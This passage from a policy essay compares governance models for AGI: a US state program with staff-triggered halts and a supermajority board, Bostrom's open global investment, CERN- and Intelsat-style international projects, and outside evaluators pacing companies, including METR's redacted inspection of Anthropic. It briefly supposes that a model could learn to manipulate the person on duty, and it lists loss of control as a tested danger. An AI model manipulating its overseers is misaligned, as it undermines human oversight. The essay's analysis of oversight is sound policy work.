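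Hastings-Woodhouse has done this. She takes no position on whether the United States should have a state program, and asks how one could keep the option of stopping. Her main recommendations are these:

- Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones.
- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once by telling a single person on duty. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and finally from a board.
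- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would vote at fixed points: before and after pre-training, before staff used the model internally, and before it gained access to new systems. A model would proceed only if a supermajority agreed.
- A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each of these points, and another would track China's progress. Neither would report to the people building AGI, who would have a reason to exaggerate how close China was.
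- A national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that the United States could offer China one.

She takes the idea of a power to stop from Toyota, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord that halts it. The person on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. For urgent warnings, she points to a system that American intelligence agencies set up around 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

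The advantage of a single state program is that it could apply the same limits to everyone in the country. A private company that stops when its model becomes dangerous may lose to a less careful one, and Anthropic's safety policy has explicitly allowed the company to lower its safeguards in that case. Fear of China could still lead the government to loosen its limits.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the program's staff to show with evidence that each model is safe, much as the owners of a nuclear reactor must. She thinks nobody can yet do this for systems much more capable than today's. A program that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for years, and she says its leaders should accept this. A government that had started the program to get AGI before China would be the least likely to accept such a pause.

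The precedents she cites show how the other safeguards could weaken. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but their advice was not binding. The Energy Department can reject the recommendations of the independent board that now oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. Several agencies have channels for staff to dissent, but the government's Office of Special Counsel has called the legal protection for staff who use them "untested", and managers have sometimes retaliated. Private companies are hardly a better model. Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers without giving a good explanation.

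Her design does little about the concentration of power, which she treats as outside her scope. The president could halt training immediately and would presumably choose the board's members, so the board could not fully protect the program from the president. One participant in the forum discussion, who had been drafting an essay much like Forethought's, stopped weighing the benefits of a single project after concluding that the Trump administration would put someone in charge who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

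### Shares for foreign investors

Bostrom, a philosopher who was among the first to write about superintelligence, proposes that companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including governments that compete with the United States. He calls this open global investment and would accept either one company or several. Governments would still regulate the technology and might work closely with the companies.

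In his example, no country could own more than about 20 percent of a company. Everyone could buy ordinary shares, while shares with more votes would go to citizens of countries that accepted common safety rules. Foreign owners would have less reason to sabotage a project that was earning them money, and rich Americans with shares would resist nationalization. The model also relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any institution that officials might hurriedly create for AGI.

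Bostrom argues that developing AGI in companies open to investors worldwide would be fairer than an American state program, which would exclude almost 96 percent of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. An American program would score 0.96, even if every citizen had an equal say in it. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

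That is a small improvement, and the votes could be distributed much less equally than the shares. In his illustration, the strongest shares carry 1,000 votes each and might go to founders. If those shares were 1 percent of the total and the rest had one vote each, the founders would control about 91 percent of the votes and, unlike a president, could not be voted out. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that both votes and profits should ideally be spread widely.

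His model depends more on government promises than on government money. Washington would let foreigners invest and promise never to seize the company, tax it punitively or force them to sell their shares. He suspects that a promise alone might not hold, so he suggests putting some data centers abroad. He also proposes giving a group of countries digital keys, so that the data centers would run only while enough of those countries kept sending a signal. An American government that thought AGI might decide a war would be very unlikely to let foreigners switch it off, and data centers scattered across the world would be harder to guard against spies. The government would also be most tempted to break its promise once the company became powerful enough to be worth seizing.

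Bostrom concedes that shares would not persuade China to give up its own projects today, and might only reduce their urgency or scale. He also thinks that if AI began to improve very quickly, the company and the government might have to work together unusually closely, through anything from regular meetings with a task force to a formal partnership. The model might then turn into soft nationalization, though many more people would have a financial reason to object.

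### A project that several countries share

An international project could end the race with China by including it, which no American program can do. A participant in the forum discussion thought the case for this was stronger than the case for an American merger. Nobody can regulate competition between the United States and China the way Washington can regulate competition between American companies.

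One of the two precedents people usually have in mind is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and run together. An AI version would need a treaty and large sums of public money, and Bostrom expects it to be slow. It would also have to keep dangerous AI models secret with a staff drawn from many countries, a problem CERN has never faced because it doesn't need to hide its discoveries.

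Intelsat was a Washington-based consortium that built a worldwide satellite communications network. Its member countries were shareholders, with votes roughly in proportion to their investment and their use of the network. The United States dominated at first and gradually lost influence. In an interview about an AI version of Intelsat, Forethought describes the approach as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project. Its researchers think such a voting structure might persuade the United States to lead a coalition, since the country would begin with the most votes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English for the version its author prefers.

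Neither model would stop countries from competing unless those countries also agreed to shut down their own projects. The Soviet Union, for example, built a rival satellite network called Intersputnik. Governments would therefore have to ban private AGI work at home, pay for the joint project and let inspectors check that they complied. Another participant doubted that they would comply, and expected each great power to run a secret project using what its scientists learned in the joint one. Bostrom thinks that such an agreement looks remote, and that if the great powers became willing to make one, they might also be willing to rely on a jointly owned company.

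### Pacing companies with outside evaluators

In 2026 the leaders of some AI companies began asking for slower progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. In four years, he wrote, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. He wanted Congress to require qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

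In September he added a pledge to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen the groups well but given them much less access than Altman had promised. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also published a measure of how well its models predict text, which it suggests could help people track the speed of progress.

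One inspection has already shown how much such visits can reveal and how much a company can withhold. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The public had no other independent source for this finding, which was unflattering to a company whose head had just called for slower progress. But Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

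Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's summary of evidence they cannot see. A government inspector with a security clearance could read the redacted parts without publishing them.

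*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a more cautious version. Most of them work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and they are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. Under their plan, the government would decide in advance when AI that automates AI research becomes a severe risk. Companies that reached that point would get incentives to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing systems. They want to avoid rules that concentrate power in a few companies or penalize the more careful ones.

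Pacing costs a government less than a state program, but it needs a law and a capable agency. In 2026 members of Congress introduced bills that would give officials some of the information they would need. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only internally. Officials would learn about a dangerous model from these reports, but they would not gain the power to stop it. For that they would need something like the agency Amodei described, with staff who understood the models well enough to overrule their developers.

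A critic in the forum discussion thought that rules this strict would amount to centralization, since one authority would decide who could train which models. The note's defender replied that an agency that can refuse permission is still very different from a project that alone controls the most powerful AI. Both have a point, since an agency could misuse its veto to favor certain companies or punish the president's critics, but it would have no superintelligence of its own to use against them.
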